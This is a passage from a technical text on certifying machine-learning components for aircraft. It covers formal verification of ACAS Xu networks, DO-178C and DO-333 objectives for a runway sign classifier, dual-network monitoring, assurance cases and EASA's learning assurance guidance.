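A complete solver always reaches an answer if it has enough time. In this example, it can split the problem into two cases, depending on whether the first unit is on. If the unit is on, x₁ is larger than x₂, so h₂ is 0 and the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If the unit is off, the output is h₂, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

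Each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases a proof must cover, just as it may double the number of activation patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that this verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Solvers can skip most cases in practice, because a unit that stays on throughout the region needs no split. Tighter bounds settle more units. The best current tools bound each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. When s lies between −1 and 1, for example, max(0, s) is never more than (s + 1)/2. Applied to both units, this gives

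h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, which proves the property without any splitting. For larger networks, tools combine the two ideas by calculating bounds for a region, splitting it where the bounds are too loose, and repeating.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers have tried these methods most often on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that it is clear of conflict. Its designers calculated a score for each of these five options in every situation and stored the scores in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table with seven variables, including the distance to the other aircraft, both speeds and the previous advice. Even after the designers shrank it by a factor of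 180, the table has 120 million grid points and takes up more than 2 GB, while older avionics can hold roughly 120 MB.

Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. They used 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which left five inputs per network. In ten million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.45 near-collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table.

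Good average performance does not rule out a dangerous error in a particular situation. In 2017 Katz and colleagues therefore checked ten properties on prototype networks with 300 units each. For one property, they proved that none of the 42 networks they checked ever reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead in certain conditions. Another proof, for a single network, took 50 hours, and some checks ran out of time.

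One counterexample showed a network departing from the table, and the developers planned to retrain it. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft was distant and slow. Thirty-five networks violated it because they strongly favoured repeating their previous advice. But the developers considered this acceptable and decided that the property was too strict.

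These checks are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. Each property concerns a single piece of advice, so even proving every property would not show that an aircraft following the networks' advice avoids a collision.

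### What current verifiers can handle

The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, performed on several of the competition's benchmarks.

| Network | Properties | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Object recognition for an indoor robot | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
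| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of weights is not decisive, since VGG-16 has 138 million. The network's structure and the size of the region also matter. For the indoor robot, the properties cover camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The percentages do not fairly measure overall ability, because the designers of some benchmarks removed the easy cases.

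Language models are even harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined whether GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, would keep predicting the same next token under tiny changes to its input. The method multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 eliminated the false guarantees that random samples and deliberate attacks had exposed, but cut the share of successful checks from 54% to 40% for one size of input region. Because the factor was justified by sampling, this is weaker evidence than a proof.

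### Credit for proof under DO-333

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with proofs. They must express each property they want to prove in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, show that the method is sound and justify its assumptions. If they analyse the design or source code, they must also show that the result holds for the executable code. They still have to run some tests on the target computer.

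A trained network suits the first condition well because it is already a mathematical formula. Soundness is less certain in practice. In the 2026 competition, the verifier NeuralSAT received 94 penalties for wrong results or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN received one. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks, despite ten penalties on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

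Developers who replace tests with proofs also need a substitute for structural coverage. DO-333 requires them to show, among other things, that their requirements are complete, meaning they specify the output for every input condition. The ten ACAS Xu properties fall far short of this because they restrict the network's advice only in certain situations. In other situations, the network could give any advice without violating them.

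EASA and Collins Aerospace examined the use of proofs in a joint project called ForMuLA, which reported in 2023. Its example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a component from sensor readings. Collins has also supplied three networks for this task to the verification competition, with three kinds of property:

- Robustness: the estimate stays within limits when some readings change by 5% to 40%.
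- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the expected direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%.
- If-then rules: readings in given ranges produce an estimate in a given range.

Citing the project's report, Collins calls checks of correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions. The checks are still far from a complete specification, because the first two kinds apply only around sampled points. Seven tools settled all 62 properties in 2026, so for networks of this kind the limiting factor is which properties engineers can write down.

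The project also found that proof does not solve the problem of data quality. According to Stefani and colleagues, it used statistical tests to compare the durations of flight phases in its data with the intended distributions. The tests could reject data that looked like a good match, and were less reliable when data were scarce.

### Safety nets

ACAS Xu is unusual because its original table is a complete requirement, at least at the grid points. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., August 2026) used such tables to guarantee the output of the simplified collision-avoidance systems HCAS and VCAS.

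The developers ran the trained networks at every grid point and compared the results with the table. Wherever the advice differed, they stored the correct advice in a list called the safety net. In flight, the software would round the current situation to the nearest grid point and check the list. It would use the stored advice if the point was listed and run the network otherwise. It would not need to detect errors in flight, because the developers had already found every error on the grid.

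| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where network and table agree | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the list of errors | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system gives the table's advice at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is, though a less accurate network makes the list longer. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's generalisation objective with an error of exactly zero, and that the complete comparison also counts as requirements-based verification.

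On these small grids, the network saves no memory. The paper compares its totals with the 4 GiB or more that a full ACAS X table would need, but that table covers many more situations and stores scores as well as advice. A plain array with one byte of advice per grid point would give identical results and need only about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets. The paper estimates that a more compact list would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but packing two pieces of advice into each byte would shrink the plain array to 17 MiB.

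It might do so on the full problem, which the study did not attempt. A full ACAS Xu grid would have about 1.2 billion points per network, roughly 22,000 times as many as HCAS. Christensen and colleagues expect a production system to be considerably larger and present theirs as a demonstration of the method. It also discards the scores, which Julian and colleagues needed to average over several possible positions when sensors are imprecise and to combine advice about several aircraft.

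The guarantee applies only at grid points, and between them the system depends on rounding. Damour and colleagues built an earlier version in 2021 that avoided this by dividing the input space into boxes. They tried to prove that the network's advice agreed with the table throughout each box, and stored the boxes where the proof failed. This method covers continuous regions, but they restricted the problem to fixed speeds and a single value of the time variable, which still left 304,000 boxes.

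Both versions treat the table as correct, even though it led to some near-collisions in simulation. They also need an input space small enough to list or divide. A greyscale image of 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 brightness levels, has about 10²⁴⁰ possible values, and nobody has a table of the correct outputs for them.

### When nobody can write the property

A network that looks for runways should report one if and only if the image contains one. A verifier cannot check this without a mathematical definition of the images that contain runways, and engineers have no such definition for runways or for airport signs.

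Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take one labelled image and show that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This rules out some sudden changes in output, but it provides little assurance against snow, glare or a different viewing angle, which can alter many pixels substantially. The proof also relies on the label being correct. If the network and the person who labelled the image both mistook a taxiway for a runway, the proof would show that the network makes the same mistake on every slightly altered version of the image.

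A generator network can partly work around the missing definition. In one competition benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, and a second network generates those images from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, so engineers can state properties in terms of position and heading. Nine tools settled all 60 properties, proving 59 and finding one violation. However, the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that these represent the images the real camera will capture.

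### Real numbers and aircraft computers

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, while the aircraft computer rounds after each operation. The difference matters most near a boundary between two outputs. When the competition's organisers checked counterexamples, they found that a borderline input could violate a property in one program and satisfy it in another. They chose a fixed software version and created a separate category for violations that held only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Verifiers can also make rounding errors. Katz and colleagues monitored these in 2017 but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

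Developers can allow for rounding by proving a stronger property. Suppose every score computed on the aircraft differs from its exact value by at most δ. If the proof shows that the best option leads by more than 2δ, rounding cannot change the advice. The limit δ must hold for every input in the region, so a close match on test samples, as with the helicopter weight estimator, is not enough. This approach fails where the best advice changes from one option to another, because the two scores are equal there.

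Safety nets have an advantage here because developers can repeat the full comparison on the aircraft computer. On a workstation, the vertical system took about 46 microseconds per input, so checking all 36.5 million grid points would take less than half an hour. An avionics processor would be slower, but the results would reflect that processor's actual rounding.

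## The DO-178C objectives one by one

Formal proof can replace some reviews and tests, but an applicant has to account for every objective that applies at the software's level. In a paper first presented in 2021, Dmitriev and colleagues went through the level D objectives and concluded that a frozen neural network can meet all of them. Two years later, Dmitriev and colleagues went through the level C objectives, using their runway sign classifier as the example. They concluded that a frozen network cannot meet three of these objectives and meets a fourth only trivially, and they rely on a second network to compensate.

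### The runway sign classifier

The classifier finds airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe three systems that could use the same network. The level each system requires depends on how it uses the network's output. The first reads signs aloud to the pilot, who can still see them, so a failure has only minor effects and level D is enough. The second warns the crew about a sign they must not pass and brakes if they do not react, though the pilot can override it. It needs level C. The third steers an aircraft that taxis by itself, which calls for level B or A.

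The level D version uses YOLOv2, a compact network for finding objects in images. It takes a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, puts a box around each sign, and classifies the sign as mandatory instruction (red) or information (yellow). Conventional character-recognition software then reads the text in each box.

The researchers found no public collection of airport sign images, so they wrote a program that moved a virtual camera around four airports in the FlightGear simulator and labelled each image automatically. Of the 500 images in the final set, 55% were for training, 15% for tuning and 30% for testing. They also labelled about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network had to find at least 95% of the signs, and it found more than 99% of those in the combined test images.

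An assessor would consider this evidence weak. Even if the network missed nothing in 50 real frames, its true miss rate could be as high as 6% by the 3/n rule for failure-free tests, so the real images alone cannot confirm the 95% requirement. The developers also studied failures on the test images, corrected the data and retrained the network until it passed, so those images were no longer an independent check.

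The robustness tests were lenient. In darkness or poor visibility, the network passed if it either found the sign or reported nothing, and in images without a sign it passed if it reported nothing. A network that never reported a sign would have passed every robustness test. This may be acceptable for a system that reads signs aloud, but in the level C system an unreported sign could mean a missed warning.

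### Why level D is within reach

Half of the 26 objectives at level D concern planning, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the authority, and are much the same for a network as for other software. Ordinary version control tools handle large sets of images poorly, so the 2023 team used an extension that stores the images on a server and tracks a small reference file. In their plans, developers can describe problems specific to machine learning under a heading DO-178C provides for additional considerations.

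The other 13 objectives mostly concern writing the high-level requirements and testing the finished program against them. None requires the developer to produce or check low-level requirements. Since Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained model as low-level requirements, the network belongs to a stage of development that the level D objectives do not cover. Structural coverage and traceability to the weights, the two areas where networks do worst, become mandatory only at level C.

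The level D result also depends on two classification choices, one of which concerns the weights. Level D requires any parameter data file to be correct and complete. Dmitriev and colleagues avoid this objective by making the weights part of the model description. The objective would have applied if they had loaded the weights as parameter data, as the developers of the helicopter weight estimator do.

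The other choice is to treat the requirements from which a model is developed as both system requirements and high-level requirements, which DO-331, the supplement on model-based development, allows. This automatically satisfies the objectives that require high-level requirements to comply with system requirements and trace to them.

This shortcut can hide mismatches between requirements, as it does for the classifier. The system requirements include recognising signs up to 75 metres away, and the network has to recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels tall. The data requirements added in 2023 cover distances of only 10 to 16 metres. A sign that is 30 pixels tall at 16 metres would be about 6 pixels tall at 75 metres through the same camera, below the network's minimum. The developers chose many of these numbers arbitrarily for a hypothetical system, so the mismatch poses no danger, but a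 real comparison between the two sets of requirements should have revealed it.

Meeting the objectives did not guarantee approval either. According to *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, a 2022 talk on the classifier, authorities then had no recognised means of compliance for machine learning, even at low criticality. Level D is still the natural level for early approvals, because it requires the least argument about the network's internals and errors have only minor consequences. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) also limits its proposal to low-criticality systems.

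### Sorting the objectives

Level C adds 36 objectives. Dmitriev and colleagues analyse 20 of them, along with three from DO-331 about testing a model by simulation. They leave out the other 16, on matters such as source code and planning, because they expect conventional practice to be sufficient. The table combines the two analyses. DO-178C lists its objectives in tables A-1 to A-10, so A-4#6 means the sixth objective in table A-4.

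| Result | Objectives | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Met as usual | Planning (A-1), configuration management (A-8), quality assurance (A-9), liaison (A-10) | Conventional practice |
| Met as usual | High-level requirements and architecture (A-2#1–3; A-3#1, 2, 4–7) | Mostly peer review |
| Met as usual | Source code and executable code (A-2#6, 7; most of A-5; A-6#1, 2, 5); test coverage of high-level requirements (A-7#3) | Conventional reviews and tests |
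| Met by treating the model as low-level requirements | Design exists, complies with the high-level requirements and is accurate and consistent (A-2#4; A-4#1, 2, 7–9) | The trained model and tests of it |
| Met by treating the model as low-level requirements | Design conforms to standards (A-4#5, 12) | Peer review of the model |
| Met by treating the model as low-level requirements | Code complies with the design and is robust; test procedures and results are correct (A-6#3, 4; A-7#1, 2) | Tests of the model only, not of flight code |
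| Met in form, showing little | Statement coverage (A-7#7); at higher levels, also decision coverage and MC/DC (A-7#6, 5) | A single input can cover all the code |
| Not achievable | Derived low-level requirements go to the safety engineers (A-2#5); low-level requirements trace to high-level ones (A-4#6); tests cover the low-level requirements (A-7#4) | A second network and a monitor |
| Left out | Coverage of data and control coupling, meaning how components exchange data and affect one another's execution (A-7#8) | Conventional methods, not carried out |
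| Left out | Parameter data file is correct and complete (A-5#8) | Weights not treated as parameter data |

The 2023 paper reports that the project met 14 of its 23 objectives directly, covered four by testing the model alone and justified five by redundancy, but its detailed analysis cites redundancy for only four (A-2#5, A-4#6, A-7#4 and A-7#7). The fifth appears to be A-7#8, which the paper describes as achievable by ordinary methods but leaves out of the study.

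An assessor could also question some of the 14 objectives that the project met directly. In conventional development, reviewers compare the detailed design with the high-level requirements and testers later run the code, so the tests may catch an error that the review missed. For the classifier, tests of the model replace both the design review and the tests of the flight code, so an error that they miss could escape both checks. Peer reviewers can confirm that the network's layers follow a modelling standard, but they cannot judge the weights by reading them.

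### What the level C result depends on

For level C, the developers added a second network, Faster R-CNN. It first proposes regions that might contain a sign and then classifies them, whereas YOLOv2 does everything in one pass. A different person developed Faster R-CNN, in Python instead of MATLAB, and trained it on images from a different simulator, X-Plane.

A conventional program, the safety monitor, compares the two results. If the networks report the same class and their boxes overlap sufficiently, it passes on YOLOv2's answer. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. It measures overlap as

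overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

On the test images, the average overlap was 0.66. The developers set the threshold at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, and did not derive it from the size of error that would be dangerous. At that threshold, two boxes of equal size count as agreeing even if they share slightly less than half their area.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) argue for this design in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*. If two networks are dissimilar and independent, each can be developed to level D while the whole system meets level C. Neither network then has to meet the four troublesome objectives, which do not apply at level D.

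The level C result therefore depends on redundancy. If an assessor accepts that the networks are independent, neither has to meet the added level C objectives, though the project met 14 of them anyway. Otherwise, at least four objectives remain unresolved.

If each network is wrong on 1% of images and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one image in 10,000. If they share half their errors, both will be wrong on one in 200, fifty times as often. The 2023 study measures how far the boxes overlap but does not report how often both networks make the same mistake. The networks made so few errors on the test images that this count would not have been very informative.

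The two networks will probably share some errors because both datasets come from simulators and follow the same data requirements. Both datasets are likely to lack any condition that the requirements omit. The developers required different hardware for the two networks but tested only the models.

DO-178C treats dissimilar versions of a program mainly as extra protection once each version has met the verification objectives for its level, because how dissimilar they are usually can't be measured. But it allows less verification if the safety assessment finds the resulting loss of function acceptable. This helps the sign classifier, since the crew can taxi without it, but it would not help an aircraft that relied on the classifier to steer. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) note that the aviation literature offers relatively little guidance on how architecture affects safety requirements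 and the ease of assurance.

### Alternative methods

DO-178C lets applicants use methods it does not describe if they show that the method satisfies the objective, explain in their plans why it is adequate, and obtain the authority's agreement. Whether this helps the classifier depends on the purpose of each objective it cannot meet in the normal way.

Statement coverage should reveal behaviour that the tests never exercised. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest recording the range of each unit's output on normal inputs and using these ranges in flight to recognise abnormal inputs. This check would raise an alarm in the example of the distance network the first time its extra unit, which turns on only when x₁ exceeds 100, turned on. It would do part of what coverage is meant to do, but in flight rather than before approval. It would not catch a misread sign that produced ordinary values throughout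 the network. The developers say the method needs further evaluation.

For traceability, the links between requirements and images are a partial substitute, because they can expose forgotten requirements but not extraneous behaviour.

A second network is not an alternative method of meeting the objective on derived requirements, because it does not let safety engineers examine the behaviour that training added. The developers would have to use a system-level argument to convince the authority that the unexamined behaviour can do no serious harm.

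### The Overarching Properties

A more radical approach replaces the list of objectives altogether. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets out three properties that a group convened by the FAA intended as sufficient grounds for approving a product:

- Intent: the written description of the product's behaviour correctly and completely captures what the stakeholders need, including what safety and regulations require.
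- Correctness: the product does what this description requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact, meaning that it does not undermine the safety assessment.

Holloway's text is not official guidance, and he acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown the three properties to be sufficient. The group tried to write fixed criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, but case studies completed in 2018 exposed deficiencies in that approach. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, therefore warn against treating the properties as a short checklist. DO-178C fixes the objectives and leaves the applicant to negotiate how to meet them, whereas an applicant using the Overarching Properties also has to propose and justify the objectives.

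The sign classifier would have trouble satisfying all three properties. Its requirements do not yet establish intent, because the distances in the system requirements and the data requirements do not match. The 95% target is also an average, which could hide poor performance in snow. Showing correctness would require evidence covering all known normal and abnormal conditions, which a few hundred images cannot provide.

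Innocuity looks more promising, because it could serve the purpose of traceability and structural coverage without requiring either. But it applies to "any part" of the product that the description does not require, and no one can reliably divide a network into required and unrequired parts.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) proposes listing the ways in which the network's behaviour could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, instead of looking for parts of the network that no requirement calls for. Requirements on the network's software or on a downstream system must then address each item on the list. An incorrect output belongs on the list even if the network meets its accuracy requirement. Employees of companies in the GE group wrote the report for the FAA, but it is not FAA policy.

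For the sign classifier, the list would include a missed sign, a false sign, a wrong class and a misplaced box. The monitor can catch many of these errors if only one network makes them. If both networks make the same error, only the pilot can catch it. The case for innocuity therefore depends, like the level C result, on the unproven independence of the two networks.

Paul and colleagues apply their method to a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, each feed a separate unit containing a network. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

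Two units agreeing on the same wrong position would not trigger that requirement. The report does not require the three networks to differ, and darkness could affect all of them at once. The example network's average squared error, summed over its two outputs, was 15.7 at night and between 2.7 and 3.7 in the other conditions. All its training images came from a simulated camera on the right wing, so they do not show what the other two cameras would see. The report offers the three units only as a simple illustration. It leaves open how to quantify the failure probability of such networks and how to detect their failures in flight.

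Daw and Holloway cite an earlier GE study of a neural network that monitors the health of a flight recorder's backup battery. The study established innocuity but could not fully establish intent or correctness, because of doubts about whether the data were representative. The system was level D, meaning that its failure would have only minor consequences. When the consequences of failure are more serious, more of a network's possible errors are unacceptable, and innocuity is harder to show.

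### Assurance cases

Showing that a product has the Overarching Properties requires an explicit argument. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) gives guidance on writing and judging these arguments, which are a form of assurance case. Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *DesCert*, define an assurance case as claims supported by arguments and evidence. They think a good one makes it easy for a sceptical reviewer to find flaws by examining one step at a time. DO-178C leaves most of its own argument implicit, so Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct it.

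The developers of the sign classifier did not write an assurance case, but their level C argument might look like this:

1. Each network finds at least 95% of the signs in the intended conditions.
2. The two networks rarely make the same mistake.
3. The monitor detects disagreements and marks the output as invalid.
4. The crew can taxi safely when the output is invalid.
5. Therefore, the system rarely misleads the crew.

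Developers can verify the monitor by conventional means, and the safety assessment can cover whether the crew can manage without the system. Tests of each network provide some evidence for the 95% claim, but little for real images. The claim about shared mistakes is the weakest, because it rests almost entirely on differences in how the developers built the networks.

Setting out the argument this way also helps to determine how much evidence is missing. To show with 95% confidence that the networks are both wrong on the same image less than once in 10,000 images, testers would need about 30,000 independent, labelled images with no shared errors. That is 60 times the size of the original synthetic dataset. Developers can use an assurance case to decide where to focus their effort, but it does not reduce the evidence they need.

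The UK's Military Aviation Authority also combines argument, evidence and architecture. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) treats AI like any other way of developing a system, so developers must assure its output to the required level with enough evidence of the right kind. The regulator finds the most significant differences in low-level requirements and their verification, which also cause problems for the sign classifier. It says it cannot yet prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation". It recommends frozen models, a defined operational domain and, where possible, designs that make the AI component less critical, for example by adding monitors built with traditional techniques.

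If a developer cannot show compliance because no suitable standard exists, the Military Aviation Authority still expects a safety case supported by trials, tests and analysis, and continued monitoring in service for evidence against that case. But the Authority warns that testing is "no substitute for appropriate development assurance". An assessor who took this view would probably approve of the classifier's monitor but object to using tests of the model in place of a design review.

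The regulator also suggests that when AI replaces or supplements an existing method, including human judgement, developers should consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be appropriate to show that the new system is at least equivalent overall. For the sign classifier, this would mean finding out how often pilots miss or misread signs in similar conditions. Neither study of the classifier compares its 95% target with pilots' performance.

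## EASA's learning assurance

Applicants who replace a DO-178C objective with another method have to justify the replacement themselves, project by project. To spare them some of this work, EASA wrote a common set of objectives for machine learning and published it in March 2024 in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The objectives are not binding, and EASA does not present them as definitive, but it can apply them to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records what the agency expects of that applicant.

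EASA keeps requirements-based development for the system as a whole and changes the method only for the machine-learning part. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that developers may find it difficult to describe this part's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next. Developers therefore have to show that the data and training were sound, and that the trained model works on data that was not used to train it.

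EASA defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise sufficiently and be sufficiently robust. The first part of this definition, on correcting errors, closely follows the definition of development assurance. The second part is new because developers of conventional software do not have to show that a program generalises from examples.

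### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right side runs back up through tests of ever larger parts of the system. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. For the runway sign classifier, the process would look like this:

1. **Requirements.** Developers state what the network must do and define its ODD. They start from the conditions in which the whole system operates and add details that matter to the network, such as blur from a vibrating camera.
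2. **Data management.** They collect, label and clean images, then divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. **Learning management.** Before training, they choose the type of network, the error measure and the performance they expect.
4. **Training.** They train the network, measure it on the validation set, and change the settings until it performs well enough.
5. **Verification of the trained model.** They run it on the test set and try sensor noise, snow, fog and images from outside the ODD.
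6. **Implementation.** They convert the model for the aircraft's computer and develop the inference code under ordinary software standards.
7. **Verification on the target.** They test the converted model on the same test set, then integrate it with the camera and the rest of the system.
8. **Final checks.** They go back over the data, the ODD and the tests to confirm that these were adequate.

Each V ends with a verified model, the first on the training computer and the second on the aircraft's computer. Developers will usually repeat parts of the process several times. EASA warns that if they correct the data or the training because of test results, they may need a new test set, as the developers of the sign classifier would have.

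### Assuring the data

Developers first write data quality requirements, which state, for example, how accurate the labels must be and where the data may come from. Objective DM-07 requires them to verify the data against these requirements throughout data management. They must check the data's completeness, representativeness, accuracy and traceability, and the independence of the training, validation and test sets.

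To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the examples in each, much as Stefani and colleagues did with their bins. This is harder for images, because nobody can list every possible background. One option is a separate program that estimates the probability that a dataset comes from the ODD. Developers would test whether this program scores suitable data high and unsuitable data low. But the MLEAP project found that experts still have to judge the results.

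Traceability means something different here than in DO-178C. Developers must be able to trace each dataset back to its sources and reproduce every operation they performed on it. This would help them find a faulty cropping step that cut the edges off some signs, but not understand why the trained network reacts to a particular sign.

EASA's text on independence is slightly inconsistent. One note would let low-criticality projects share some data between the training and test sets, but the suggested method for DM-07 rules out any shared data point in safety-related applications. Even the stricter rule, read literally, would let a developer put neighbouring video frames from the same landing in different sets.

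At the end of the process, objective DM-08 requires another check of the ODD and all three datasets. The check comes this late because developers often learn during training that they have defined the ODD too broadly or missed a condition. EASA allows them to narrow the ODD to the region where the network performs well. This is a legitimate way to make a network safer, provided that the system can detect when it has left that region.

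### Counterparts in DO-178C

The table pairs EASA's main objectives with the DO-178C objectives closest to them in purpose. The pairings are approximate because the two lists divide the work differently.

| EASA objective | What the developer does | Closest DO-178C counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| DA-08, DA-09 | Sends derived requirements to the safety engineers and validates them | Derived low-level requirements go to the safety engineers (A-2#5) |
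| DM-07 | Verifies the data throughout data management | Requirements and design are accurate and consistent (A-3#2, A-4#2) |
| DM-08 | Rechecks the ODD and datasets at the end | Structural coverage (A-7#5–7), in purpose only |
| LM-02 | Sets requirements for the model and its training, including expected performance | Design conforms to standards (A-4#5) |
| LM-03 | Qualifies the training software and hardware | Tool qualification |
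| LM-04, LM-14 | States a limit on the generalisation error, then checks it | None |
| LM-05 | Records training curves and validation results | None |
| LM-06 | Documents changes such as quantisation and assesses their effect | Repeated review after a design change |
| LM-09, LM-10 | Measures performance on the test set and tests against requirements | Design complies with high-level requirements (A-4#1) |
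| LM-16 | Confirms that verification of the model is complete | Test coverage of requirements (A-7#3, 4) |
| IMP-06 | Shows that conversion has not harmed the model | Executable code complies with the design (A-6#3) |
| EXP-03 | Chooses methods for explaining the model | Design traces to high-level requirements (A-4#6), in part |

LM-03 treats the training program somewhat like a compiler. A bug in it could produce bad weights from good data, so developers have to state how far they rely on it and qualify it accordingly. LM-06 covers changes made after training, such as quantisation or pruning, which removes weights. If such a change affects the network's behaviour, developers have to return to the first V and verify the changed model. Changes that do not affect its behaviour belong to implementation, where IMP-06 requires much the same evidence as the developers of the helicopter weight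 estimator collected.

The sign classifier could not meet DO-178C's objective on derived requirements because nobody could list the behaviour that training had added. DA-08 is easier to meet because it covers requirements that people write during data management, training and implementation, such as a limit on image brightness. The safety engineers receive these requirements, but no account of behaviour that the network learned and nobody wrote down. DA-08 therefore meets the original objective only for requirements that people could already list.

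EASA replaces structural coverage with coverage of the ODD. The final checks are meant to support confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour, and under LM-16 they include evaluating its performance for all pairs of ODD parameters. The sign classifier's 1,296 possible combinations of conditions contain only 166 pairs of values, such as snow with night or snow with long distance, and a few dozen well-chosen images could include every pair. Developers can therefore meet this requirement, but they could miss a failure that occurs only on distant signs in snow at night. Unlike structural coverage, ODD coverage can reveal only failures under conditions that someone listed.

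Unrequested behaviour is a particular concern when developers start from a model that another company trained. Under objective RU-03, they have to analyse the functions they do not use and deactivate them. If the network recognises a thousand kinds of object, they could ignore its outputs for cats and bicycles. But the parts that recognise those objects would probably also help to recognise signs, so developers could not remove them without affecting sign recognition. If the supplier has not documented how it trained the model, the developers would have to satisfy the corresponding training objectives themselves.

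### From measured error to safety assessment

EASA may ask for a failure rate for a learned component, which it does not do for conventional software. When a safety assessment needs numbers, the measurements under LM-09 should give a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur.

Developers cannot simply use the error rate on their own data, since the network may do worse in service. LM-04 requires them to put a number on this difference, the generalisation gap. One formula in the Concept Paper is

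gap < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted probability that the limit is wrong. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, d, measures how flexible a type of network is, as the largest number of examples that networks of this type could label in every possible way. If d is one million, developers would need more than 120 billion training examples to limit the gap to one percentage point. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

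The alternative is to calculate the limit from test results, for example with Hoeffding's inequality, which does not depend on the size of the network. This needs a large test set. LM-14 also requires developers to verify the limit on the test set. That check would add almost nothing if they had calculated the limit from the same images, so they would need to hold some images back.

Suppose the sign classifier's error rate, including Hoeffding's margin, is 3.2%. If the aircraft passes ten signs per flight hour, the classifier would misread 0.32 signs per hour. The FAA's target for a major failure condition is about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The rest of the system would have to stop all but one in 32,000 misreadings from causing such a failure.

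Under EASA's procedure, developers calculate how later processing changes the failure probability, look for regions of the operational design domain where errors cluster, and then restrict the system's use or change its architecture. If the margin is still too large, they can constrain the training further. But EASA notes that these error rates are averages, and that researchers have not yet settled how to relate probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis.

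### Explainability and residual risk

EASA adds objectives on explainability because it does not expect the W-shaped process to make a complex network transparent. Explainability is the ability to give people understandable and relevant information about how a system produces its results. Pilots need a short explanation at the right moment, while engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need much more detail.

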